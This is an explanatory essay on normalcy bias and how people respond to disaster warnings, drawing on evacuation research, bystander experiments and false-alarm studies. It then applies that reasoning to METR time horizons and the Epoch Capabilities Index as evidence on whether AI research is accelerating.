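A different mistake is to attribute an unusual signal to a familiar cause. A psychology column from Kansai University of International Studies (2019) gives the example of an emergency bell in a busy station. People assume it may be a drill instead of leaving at once. The column offers no data, and the assumption is usually right. If 49 out of 50 bells are drills or faults, the chance of a fire is 2%. But suppose a person then smells smoke, which happens in half of all fires and in 1% of drills and faults. The chance of a fire is now about 50%, and anyone who still thinks it is 2% is clearly mistaken.

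People may also judge a danger by the cases they remember. *Normalcy bias*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that societies used to small hazards treat them as the upper limit. For example, they build on a flood plain once they have stopped the regular minor floods. The entry gives no data, but a calculation shows how experience can mislead. If a river has a 1% chance of a severe flood every year, a resident has a 74% chance of seeing none in 30 years, so 30 years without one is weak evidence that the house is safe.

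Ripley's interviews fit this explanation. Manuel Chea, who left the 49th floor of the north tower immediately, had lost his house to a fire the year before and had lived through several earthquakes. Paul Heck, who survived the Tenerife crash, had studied the plane's safety diagram beforehand because he had been in a theatre fire as a boy. Two cases cannot establish a rule, though, and experience may have the opposite effect. According to the US Office for Victims of Crime, communities that receive frequent warnings do make plans but gradually stop believing that disaster is close, especially when they have more immediate financial or emotional needs.

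People can also be too optimistic about themselves, accepting that a flood is coming but still expecting to be fine. Osanai quotes a definition of normalcy bias that amounts to this. The bias is hard to prove in one person, since a family whose house stands on higher ground may be right, but it is easier to detect in a group. If 1,000 households each put their own chance of flooding at 0.2%, together they expect two of their homes to flood. If the true number is ten, they are too optimistic as a group, even though nobody can say which households are wrong.

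Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one prefers. Osanai explains normalcy bias mainly as motivated reasoning that protects people from stress, and compares it to blaming the laundry when last year's clothes feel tight. Gizmodo suggests that people who keep asking others what is happening want reassurance and go on asking until they get it. But people who honestly want information also ask around. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart by counting conversations before an evacuation, because the groups differ in how they treat the answers.

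People sometimes cannot act on a warning. *When the disaster strikes* (Ayeb-Karlsson, 2021), a study of cyclones in Bangladesh, describes people who said they were unable to move away from dangerous places, and treats this as a matter of gender as well as geography. Trying to protect oneself can also cause harm. The Psychologist, a British magazine, recounts that people in one emergency hurt themselves by running into doors, and that some suffocated because they had not opened the filters on their gas masks.

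People may also hesitate to raise an alarm because they fear being wrong. Wharton's page on *The Ostrich Paradox*, a book about disaster preparedness by Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, mentions this fear of crying wolf. An AI researcher who suspects that progress is accelerating may stay silent for the same reason, without having misjudged the evidence.

### Belief and action

An example with invented numbers shows why an evacuation rate cannot measure normalcy bias. Suppose that leaving home costs $200 in travel, lodging and lost work, and that being caught in a flood costs $50,000. A resident who cares only about expected cost should leave if

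chance of flooding × $50,000 > $200,

which means if the chance is above 0.4%. Four residents receive a warning.

| Resident | True chance of flooding | Chance she believes | What she does | Error in her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.3% | stays | slightly too high |
| B | 10% | 1% | leaves | ten times too low |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | stays | a hundred times too low |
| D | 10% | 10% | stays, because she has no transport | none |

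A count of evacuees would show three residents who ignored the warning, but only C stayed because she underestimated the danger. A overestimated it and stayed for a good reason. B has the bias, but her estimate was still high enough to make her leave.

The example also shows that a warning can be worth acting on even if such warnings usually prove false. B, C and D live where nine out of ten warnings are false, but their expected loss from staying is still $5,000, which is 25 times the cost of leaving. Whether to believe a warning and whether to act on it are separate questions, and writers commonly use "normalcy bias" for mistakes about either.

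### The panic myth and other criticisms

Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare. *Victim Responses to Disaster*, a session from an American university course on the sociology of disasters, describes victims' behaviour as active and goal-directed. It also treats "disaster syndrome", the idea that survivors are too stunned to look after themselves, as a myth. In interviews with 125 survivors, the most commonly reported behaviours were supporting others and trying to save lives. According to a fact sheet from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, most people respond appropriately during a disaster, while a smaller number are disorganised and stunned.

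These findings count against the claim that most people are helpless, but they do not rule out underreaction. A calm, considerate crowd can still leave too late. Ripley agrees that panic is rare but thinks people's usual failing is moving slowly.

An official who expects panic has a reason to delay a warning, but a delay leaves people less time to check it, and their checking can then look like disbelief. Newswise's *Study Shows Post-WTC Evacuation Plans Need to Account for More Human Interruptions* reports a survey in which about half of the Trade Center evacuees did not leave the area quickly. Of these, almost 73% said they had stopped to see what was happening or to get information or help, and 53% had stopped to look for friends or colleagues. Disaster researchers call this checking and talking "milling", and it is a sensible response when the first message is vague.

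The social psychologist Katsuya Yamori makes a more basic objection in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (2009). He accepts that the concept has helped researchers identify overly optimistic decisions, but argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert and that it develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. Resident A judged the risk almost correctly, but her neighbours will remember a clear warning that she ignored if her house floods, and won't ask why she stayed if it doesn't.

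People tend to apply the label "normalcy bias" after the event. Resilience's *Normalcy Bias* (2026), a commentary on governments' handling of Covid-19, connects the bias with the second report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, published in November 2025. The label may still be right, since governments can underestimate a pandemic, but a fair judgment would have to rest on what they knew at the time.

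Yamori's claim is hard to test because researchers cannot ethically put people in mortal danger to record what they believe. Most of the evidence therefore comes from survivors' memories, which he thinks hindsight distorts. His argument is also weaker where the danger had become obvious. The official inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which Leach quotes, found that many people apparently made no attempt to leave the accommodation area, and that more would have lived if they had tried.

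### A looser concept than exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is much easier to demonstrate than normalcy bias. In an experiment like Keren's on inflation, researchers can check people's answers by calculation. No comparable test exists for normalcy bias. To identify it, researchers would need to know how likely the disaster was, what the person believed at the time, and what the person could have done about it, and they seldom know all three. They have good evidence that people delay after warnings, but much weaker evidence about how often a mistaken belief is the reason.

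The two errors can also occur separately. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, people's errors in forecasting Covid-19 cases were only weakly linked to the precautions they reported. Teaching people to compound correctly might therefore do little for those who already accept a forecast but do not act on it.

The true probability of self-accelerating AI research is even harder to establish, because there are no earlier cases to count. But a person can still underreact relative to their own beliefs. Suppose a minister puts the chance of an acceleration within three years at 10%, and agrees that a certain preparation would be worth its cost if the chance were 1%. If she could order that preparation and doesn't, she is underreacting by her own estimate, whatever the true probability is.

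## How people decide whether to act on a warning

A person who stays home after a flood warning may have slept through it, misunderstood it, doubted it or had no car. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) arranges these possibilities as a series of questions that people answer before they take a protective action. A protective action is a step that reduces harm from a threat, such as leaving the area or buying flood insurance years ahead.

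Lindell and Perry built the model from research on floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, chemical spills and nuclear accidents. They conclude that poor information causes more bad responses to disasters than faulty reasoning does. Normalcy bias explains a bad response as reluctance to believe a warning, but in this model the warning itself can also be at fault.

### From the first signal to a decision

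People start deciding whether to act when something suggests danger, such as an official message, a smell of gas or the sight of neighbours packing their cars. Some threats are easy to recognise, like the roar of a tornado. Others give ambiguous signs, like the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and radiation gives none.

A warning has to reach people, get their attention and make sense to them. Mountains block emergency weather radio along parts of the Oregon coast. Before a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, an English-language station broadcast warnings while much of the town was listening to Spanish-language stations. A warning that gives a radiation dose in millirems makes sense only to people who know the unit.

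Once people understand a warning, they ask whether the threat is real. They often get stuck on this question because they try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal. In studies of many types of disaster, people who believed more firmly in the threat were more likely to respond to it.

They then judge whether the threat affects them, based on how likely, severe and imminent they expect the harm to be. A resident who wrongly thinks her street lies outside the flood zone may believe the warning and still see no reason to leave.

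People who feel at risk need to know what to do. They recall an action they could take, copy their neighbours or follow the advice in the warning, and they delay when none of these gives them a feasible option. In notices about contaminated water, for example, officials often tell people to boil it before drinking, but not whether to boil the water they use for brushing their teeth or washing vegetables.

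Next, people compare the possible actions with each other and with carrying on as usual. A household that wants to evacuate still needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. Families rarely leave until their members have found each other or agreed on a place to meet.

The last question is whether to act now. Many people who intend to flee a hurricane wait until the last moment and forget that storms and traffic will slow them down. Someone who allows two hours for a 100-mile drive will need almost seven if the traffic moves at 15 miles an hour.

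People delay more when a threat has no date. Lindell and Perry give the example of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. If the risk is constant, that is about 3.6% a year, so a homeowner who waits another year to bolt the house to its foundation has a 96% chance of seeing no damaging earthquake in that time. People facing this kind of threat tend to follow the news passively until the earthquake happens. Warnings that AI research may accelerate have the same weakness, since nobody can say when it would happen.

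People who cannot answer one of these questions look for more information. They decide what they need to know, where to find it and whether they need it immediately. Phone lines are often overloaded in a disaster, so people turn to the news and to others nearby, who may know no more than they do. If the answers are vague, people search again, sometimes until it is too late to leave.

Few people go through every step of the model in order. An extremely credible source can get people to leave at once without explaining why. The model is better at predicting whether people will act than when. Some studies found no relationship between how much risk people perceived and how well they had prepared. Other studies linked trust in the source of information to preparation even after accounting for perceived risk, although the model implies that trust affects preparation only through perceived risk.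 Lindell and Perry say it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and that opinions about the available actions sometimes matter more than opinions about the threat.

### Milling and the content of messages

Searching for more information is part of milling, the checking and talking that also delayed many World Trade Center evacuees. In 2018, people in Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most of the residents whom researchers later questioned had looked for more information instead of immediately seeking shelter. That could have cost lives if the missile had been real, but it also gave them a chance to find out that the alert was wrong.

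Warning confirmation is the part of milling in which people check whether a warning is true, typically by asking a different source through a different channel. A confirmed warning is more likely to persuade them, but checking takes time. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls the time before people start to protect themselves "protective action initiation time". It includes milling, finding family members and getting ready, which overlap because one person can search for news while another packs. When Lindell and Perry wrote their review, they knew of no research on how long the mental part takes.

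Until 2019, emergency alerts on American mobile phones were limited to 90 characters. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) tested whether messages with more information would reduce milling, in which people search for information and confirm a warning before acting. People who saw longer messages were less inclined to mill, which should shorten the delay. But the study measured inclination, which is weaker evidence than behaviour in a real emergency, when people may also have to collect children from school.

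Two invented alerts show how the extra length could help:

- "Flood warning in this area until 9 pm. Avoid flooded roads. Check local media."
- "County Fire Department: the Ash River will flood homes south of Mill Road by 6 pm. Water may reach the ceiling. Leave by 4 pm on Route 9. Hill Street School is open to people and pets."

After reading the short alert, a resident still doesn't know who sent it, whether the water will reach her street or where she could go. The alert even tells her to look for more information. The longer one answers most of the questions in Lindell and Perry's model, so she has less to look up. If this explanation is right, a longer message helps only when the added words answer her questions, and a long message full of technical terms would not help.

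The evidence is stronger for some ingredients of a warning than for others. On specificity, Lindell and Perry argue from many studies that the more questions a message leaves open, the longer people spend seeking information. Naming a source should save time if people already trust it, but can cause delay if other sources contradict it. Lindell and Perry don't estimate how many minutes specificity or a named source saves.

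The case for telling people what to do is stronger. The disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen advised in the 1980s that warnings include at least one recommended action. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians during the Russian invasion of 2022. Participants rated messages much more effective when they included a clear evacuation plan, while how the danger was framed made little difference. They already knew that war was dangerous and wanted to know how to get out. The experiment did not measure whether they left.

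### How other people's calm becomes evidence

Mileti and Peek (2000) describe how people work out what is happening partly by watching those around them. The classic demonstration is an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students were filling in a questionnaire in a small room when smoke began to come through a wall vent. The smoke thickened until it filled the room while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

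| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% (18 of 24 students) |
| Three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% (1 of 10 students) |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups. The samples were small, but the gap between 98% and the observed 38% is hard to attribute to chance. Students who did not report the smoke often explained it as steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning.

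A student who sees two calm people may reasonably treat their calm as evidence that there is no fire. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire, and that people who knew the truth would stay calm 10% of the time in a fire and 90% of the time otherwise. After seeing two such people stay calm, he should put the chance of a fire at about 1%. But if the other two are as unsure as he is and are hiding it, they would look calm either way, and he should still put the chance at 50%. Because he also looks calm to them, three worried people can reassure one another even though none of them knows whether there is a fire.

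FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, gives diffusion of responsibility as another reason groups respond slowly. People feel less obliged to act when someone else could. Either reason could have slowed the groups of three. The results with actors show more clearly that passive companions hold people back, though the experiment cannot fully separate the two reasons.

The effect should also work in reverse, because people who see their neighbours leaving have a reason to think about leaving too.

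### Whether false alarms reduce later response

In the early 2010s, about three quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms. Many forecasters worry about a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence in data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that people respond less to warnings after false alarms. In areas where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings with no tornado) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to cause 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not whether people acted on warnings, so some unmeasured difference between the areas may explain the result.

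*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of residents of the south-eastern United States, found by contrast that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. Those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. People can hardly respond to a ratio they do not know, so the cry-wolf explanation of the casualty figures is less convincing, although a survey could miss an effect among the few people in a tornado's path. Baker (1991) also concluded from field data that most people who evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would do so again.

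In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised the students when to salt, using a different probability threshold for each group. The last column gives the total cost for a student who always followed the advice.

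| Computer advised salting if the chance of frost was at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice was wrong on 29 of 45 nights. Raising the threshold to 30% removes 11 false alarms but leaves four more freezing nights without a warning, and following the advice at that threshold costs as much as salting every night.

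In a weather-warning game, students made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly did not significantly improve their decisions or their willingness to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. In an earlier version of the game, students followed the advice for only three nights on average, and explaining the arithmetic behind it did not help.

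Students who were told the probability of frost followed the advice more often and made better decisions, perhaps because a mild night after a 30% forecast does not make the forecast look wrong. But when given only the number, students often thought a chance of about 20% was too low to act on, so a warning should give both the probability and the recommendation.

Real alerts can also lose their effect. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first but responded less as the war went on. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) estimates that the alerts prevented up to 45% of casualties early in the war. The declining response may not be a cry-wolf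 effect, because repeated trips to a shelter would tire people even if every alert were justified.

Forecasters have to trade off false alarms against missed events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings, and Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms. Yet his 2009 study with Sutter found that fewer false alarms and longer notice save about the same number of lives, so trading one for the other would not reduce casualties. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public after a false alarm, which can reduce scepticism.

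### The preparedness paradox

Acting on a warning can prevent the predicted event, and the warning then looks mistaken. This is called the preparedness paradox. It does not apply to tornado warnings, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado and forecasters can check afterwards whether they were right. Before 2000, programmers corrected large numbers of computer systems that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

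An uneventful outcome is much weaker evidence against a danger if people prepared for it. Suppose someone thinks a threat has a 50% chance of being real, and preparation would prevent 95% of real disasters of this type. If people prepare and nothing happens, she should lower her estimate only to about 49%. If nobody prepares, and a real threat would have a 95% chance of causing a disaster, the same outcome should lower it to about 5%.

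The paradox does not prove that a warning was right, since anyone whose prediction failed could claim to have prevented the disaster. Places that did not prepare provide better evidence. Critics of Y2K spending point out that countries that did much less also had few failures. For the ozone layer, scientists could measure the damaging chemicals declining after governments restricted them. If AI companies slowed down after a warning and no acceleration followed, observers would need similar evidence to know why.

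### Conditions under which warnings work

The research suggests that a warning about any threat is most likely to lead to timely action under these conditions:

- The message arrives through channels that the people at risk already use, in words they know.
- A recipient can tell from it whether she is in danger, how badly and by when. If nobody knows the date, the warning names an observable event that should trigger action.
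- It recommends at least one action that she has the time, money and transport to carry out.
- She trusts the sender, and the other sources she is likely to check agree.
- It comes early enough for her to confirm it and still act.
- She can see other people acting on it.
- It states how likely the event is, so that a false alarm does not come as a surprise.
- Afterwards, the sender explains why nothing happened, and whether the precautions were the reason.

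## What trends in AI capability can show about acceleration

Warnings that AI research has begun to accelerate itself rest partly on charts of what AI systems can do. Two of the best known show METR's time horizon and an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both measures have risen steeply for years, and observers have only a few imprecise readings from which to judge whether the pace has changed.

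### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. To find out how hard each task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then tries every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the system succeeds half the time. The curve is

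chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it, but its results varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

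A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them. When AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

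| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 trend uses old estimates for models from before 2023, because METR did not retest them.)

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. With either set of tasks, trends that start in later years show faster growth. This could mean that progress sped up, but a two-year trend is based on far fewer models than a six-year one.

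Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's new estimates put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at 60. Some of the fast growth between those models may come from crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises.

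Estimates for the same period have also changed as data came in. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

### Readings above 16 hours

To find a system's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the other 26 would take them. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

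In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two systems with true time horizons of 30 and 100 hours would both complete most of the tasks, so a few lucky runs or faulty tasks could reverse their order.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

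### Steady points, multiplying hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. By June 2026 the best score was 162.5. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

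Time horizons multiplied over the same period. The horizons below for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's January estimates, which predate a correction in March. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

| Model | Release | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
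| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |
| Straight-line forecast from o3 and GPT-5 | February 2026 | 154.7 | 6.1 hours |

The straight line predicts the index almost exactly but gives about half the true time horizon. The accuracy of the index forecast is partly luck, since a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through GPT-5 would have reached 159. A line through the same two models gives a time horizon of little more than six hours.

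Steady gains on Epoch's index are consistent with exponential growth in METR's time horizon if each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a fixed number of points. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that one doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. After three years at this pace, a score of 150 would rise 28% to 192, while the time horizon would become about 340 times as long.

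Someone who extrapolates in a straight line is therefore right about one chart and badly wrong about the other, though both describe the same models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Epoch's index and METR's horizon are both related to capability, but nobody knows whether a point on the index or a doubling of the horizon represents the same gain at the top of the chart as at the bottom.

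The choice of unit matters less when a trend changes suddenly. A smooth conversion from points to hours can bend a line gradually, but it cannot create a sudden change in slope at a particular date. Epoch AI found such a change in both charts. Growth in its index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year after April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

### Fitting an S-curve

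In the earlier example of a time horizon that levels off at 1,000 hours, the S-curve reaches 393 hours after two years, more than a third of its ceiling, while the exponential reaches 640. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. With an interval that wide, a reading of 640 hours would still be compatible with a true value of 393. METR does not fit S-curves to its data because small differences in the early readings lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

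Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve fitted the 15 time horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

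That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures error in hours. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that came closest to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. A tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is only seconds, while a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, so the fit in hours depends almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged their models on the same data they used to fit them, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

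Later models went far above the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was June 2025 for this curve. METR's estimates at the time for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that month, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had put at 289 minutes in December, was not among the 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart 11 days after the preprint's date, reached about 12 hours. That is more than three times the ceiling, and METR's change to new tasks is too small to explain the gap.

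The 12-hour reading was also evidence against a slow exponential. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have been under four hours by February.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. They treat a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one component levels off, fast growth in the next can keep the product growing almost exponentially, as long as new components keep arriving. They dated the inflection for base models to November 2024 and projected the one for reasoning to June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. By then, the best models had reached the range where METR called its readings unreliable, so METR's original chart could not show whether growth had flattened. Epoch's index showed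 no levelling off up to June.

### Who has to explain what

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the Wharton School paper by Ge and colleagues as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone analyses it. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. Official forecasters also predicted each year that growth in solar installations would level off, but it continued.

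Alexander picked cases in which forecasters expected a trend to end sooner than it did, but his example of the airspeed record shows that trends do plateau. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each took over when the previous technology reached its limits, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

He proposes that someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes use Lindy's law, under which a process lasts, on average, about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for T years has a chance of x/(T + x) of ending within the next x years. Counting from 2019, AI's current trend had run for seven years, so its chance of ending within two more was 2/9, or 22%.

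The result depends heavily on the starting date. The faster pace that Epoch measures began with reasoning models in September 2024, about two years ago. Counting from that date, the same formula gives a 50% chance that the pace changes within the next two years. A trend can also change by speeding up, so the law does not favour optimists or pessimists about AI.

Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either offer a model of the process or explain why Lindy's law does not apply. People who extrapolate exponential growth know it will end, so they should also explain when and why. A physics teacher who says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force adds that this holds only for small stretches. A chart that extends AI time horizons to 2030 without stating such a limit is an incomplete model.

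Some forecasters name a specific limit. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company can increase spending on it much faster than its total budget while it is a small share of that budget, but not once it is a large share. This explanation can be checked, so it is more useful than the remark that all exponentials end.

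### How much data a change of pace requires

AI capability could be growing faster because the pace rose once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since, or because the pace is still rising, as self-accelerating AI research would imply.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. Three measures, including Epoch's index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described these measures best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest, with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so Epoch could not give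 a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line did best, though Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The test was inconclusive because the measurement error is large. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about one doubling in each direction. If the doubling time fell from 131 days to 89, a model released six months later would be about two thirds of a doubling ahead of the old trend, which is less than that error. After a year the lead would be about 1.3 doublings. Data from several models would reveal the change sooner than data from one, but METR tests them all on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared.

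Epoch's index has the same difficulty with smaller changes. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June 2026, the score rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or 15 a year. Given Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score alone, the pace could be between about 11 and 19 points a year. The two scores are therefore not enough to tell Epoch's 14 points a year from the 16.4 of OpenAI's internal version, although they would probably reveal a doubled pace.

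Some measurement errors affect estimates of how capable AI models are much more than estimates of how fast they are improving. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic scale moves up but keeps the same slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, their fast times would make the horizons of recent models too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

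The latest such dispute concerns Anthropic's own capability index. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") puts the figure at 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. Measuring the change also does not establish how much of it AI itself caused.

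A one-off jump is easy to mistake for a faster pace. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year. A new family of models might add 7 points at once, after which the old pace resumes, or the pace might double to 28 points a year. Six months later, the index has gained 14 points in either case. After a year, it has gained 21 points with the jump and 28 with the doubled pace. Readings during the first six months would help tell the two apart, but companies release few leading models in that time.

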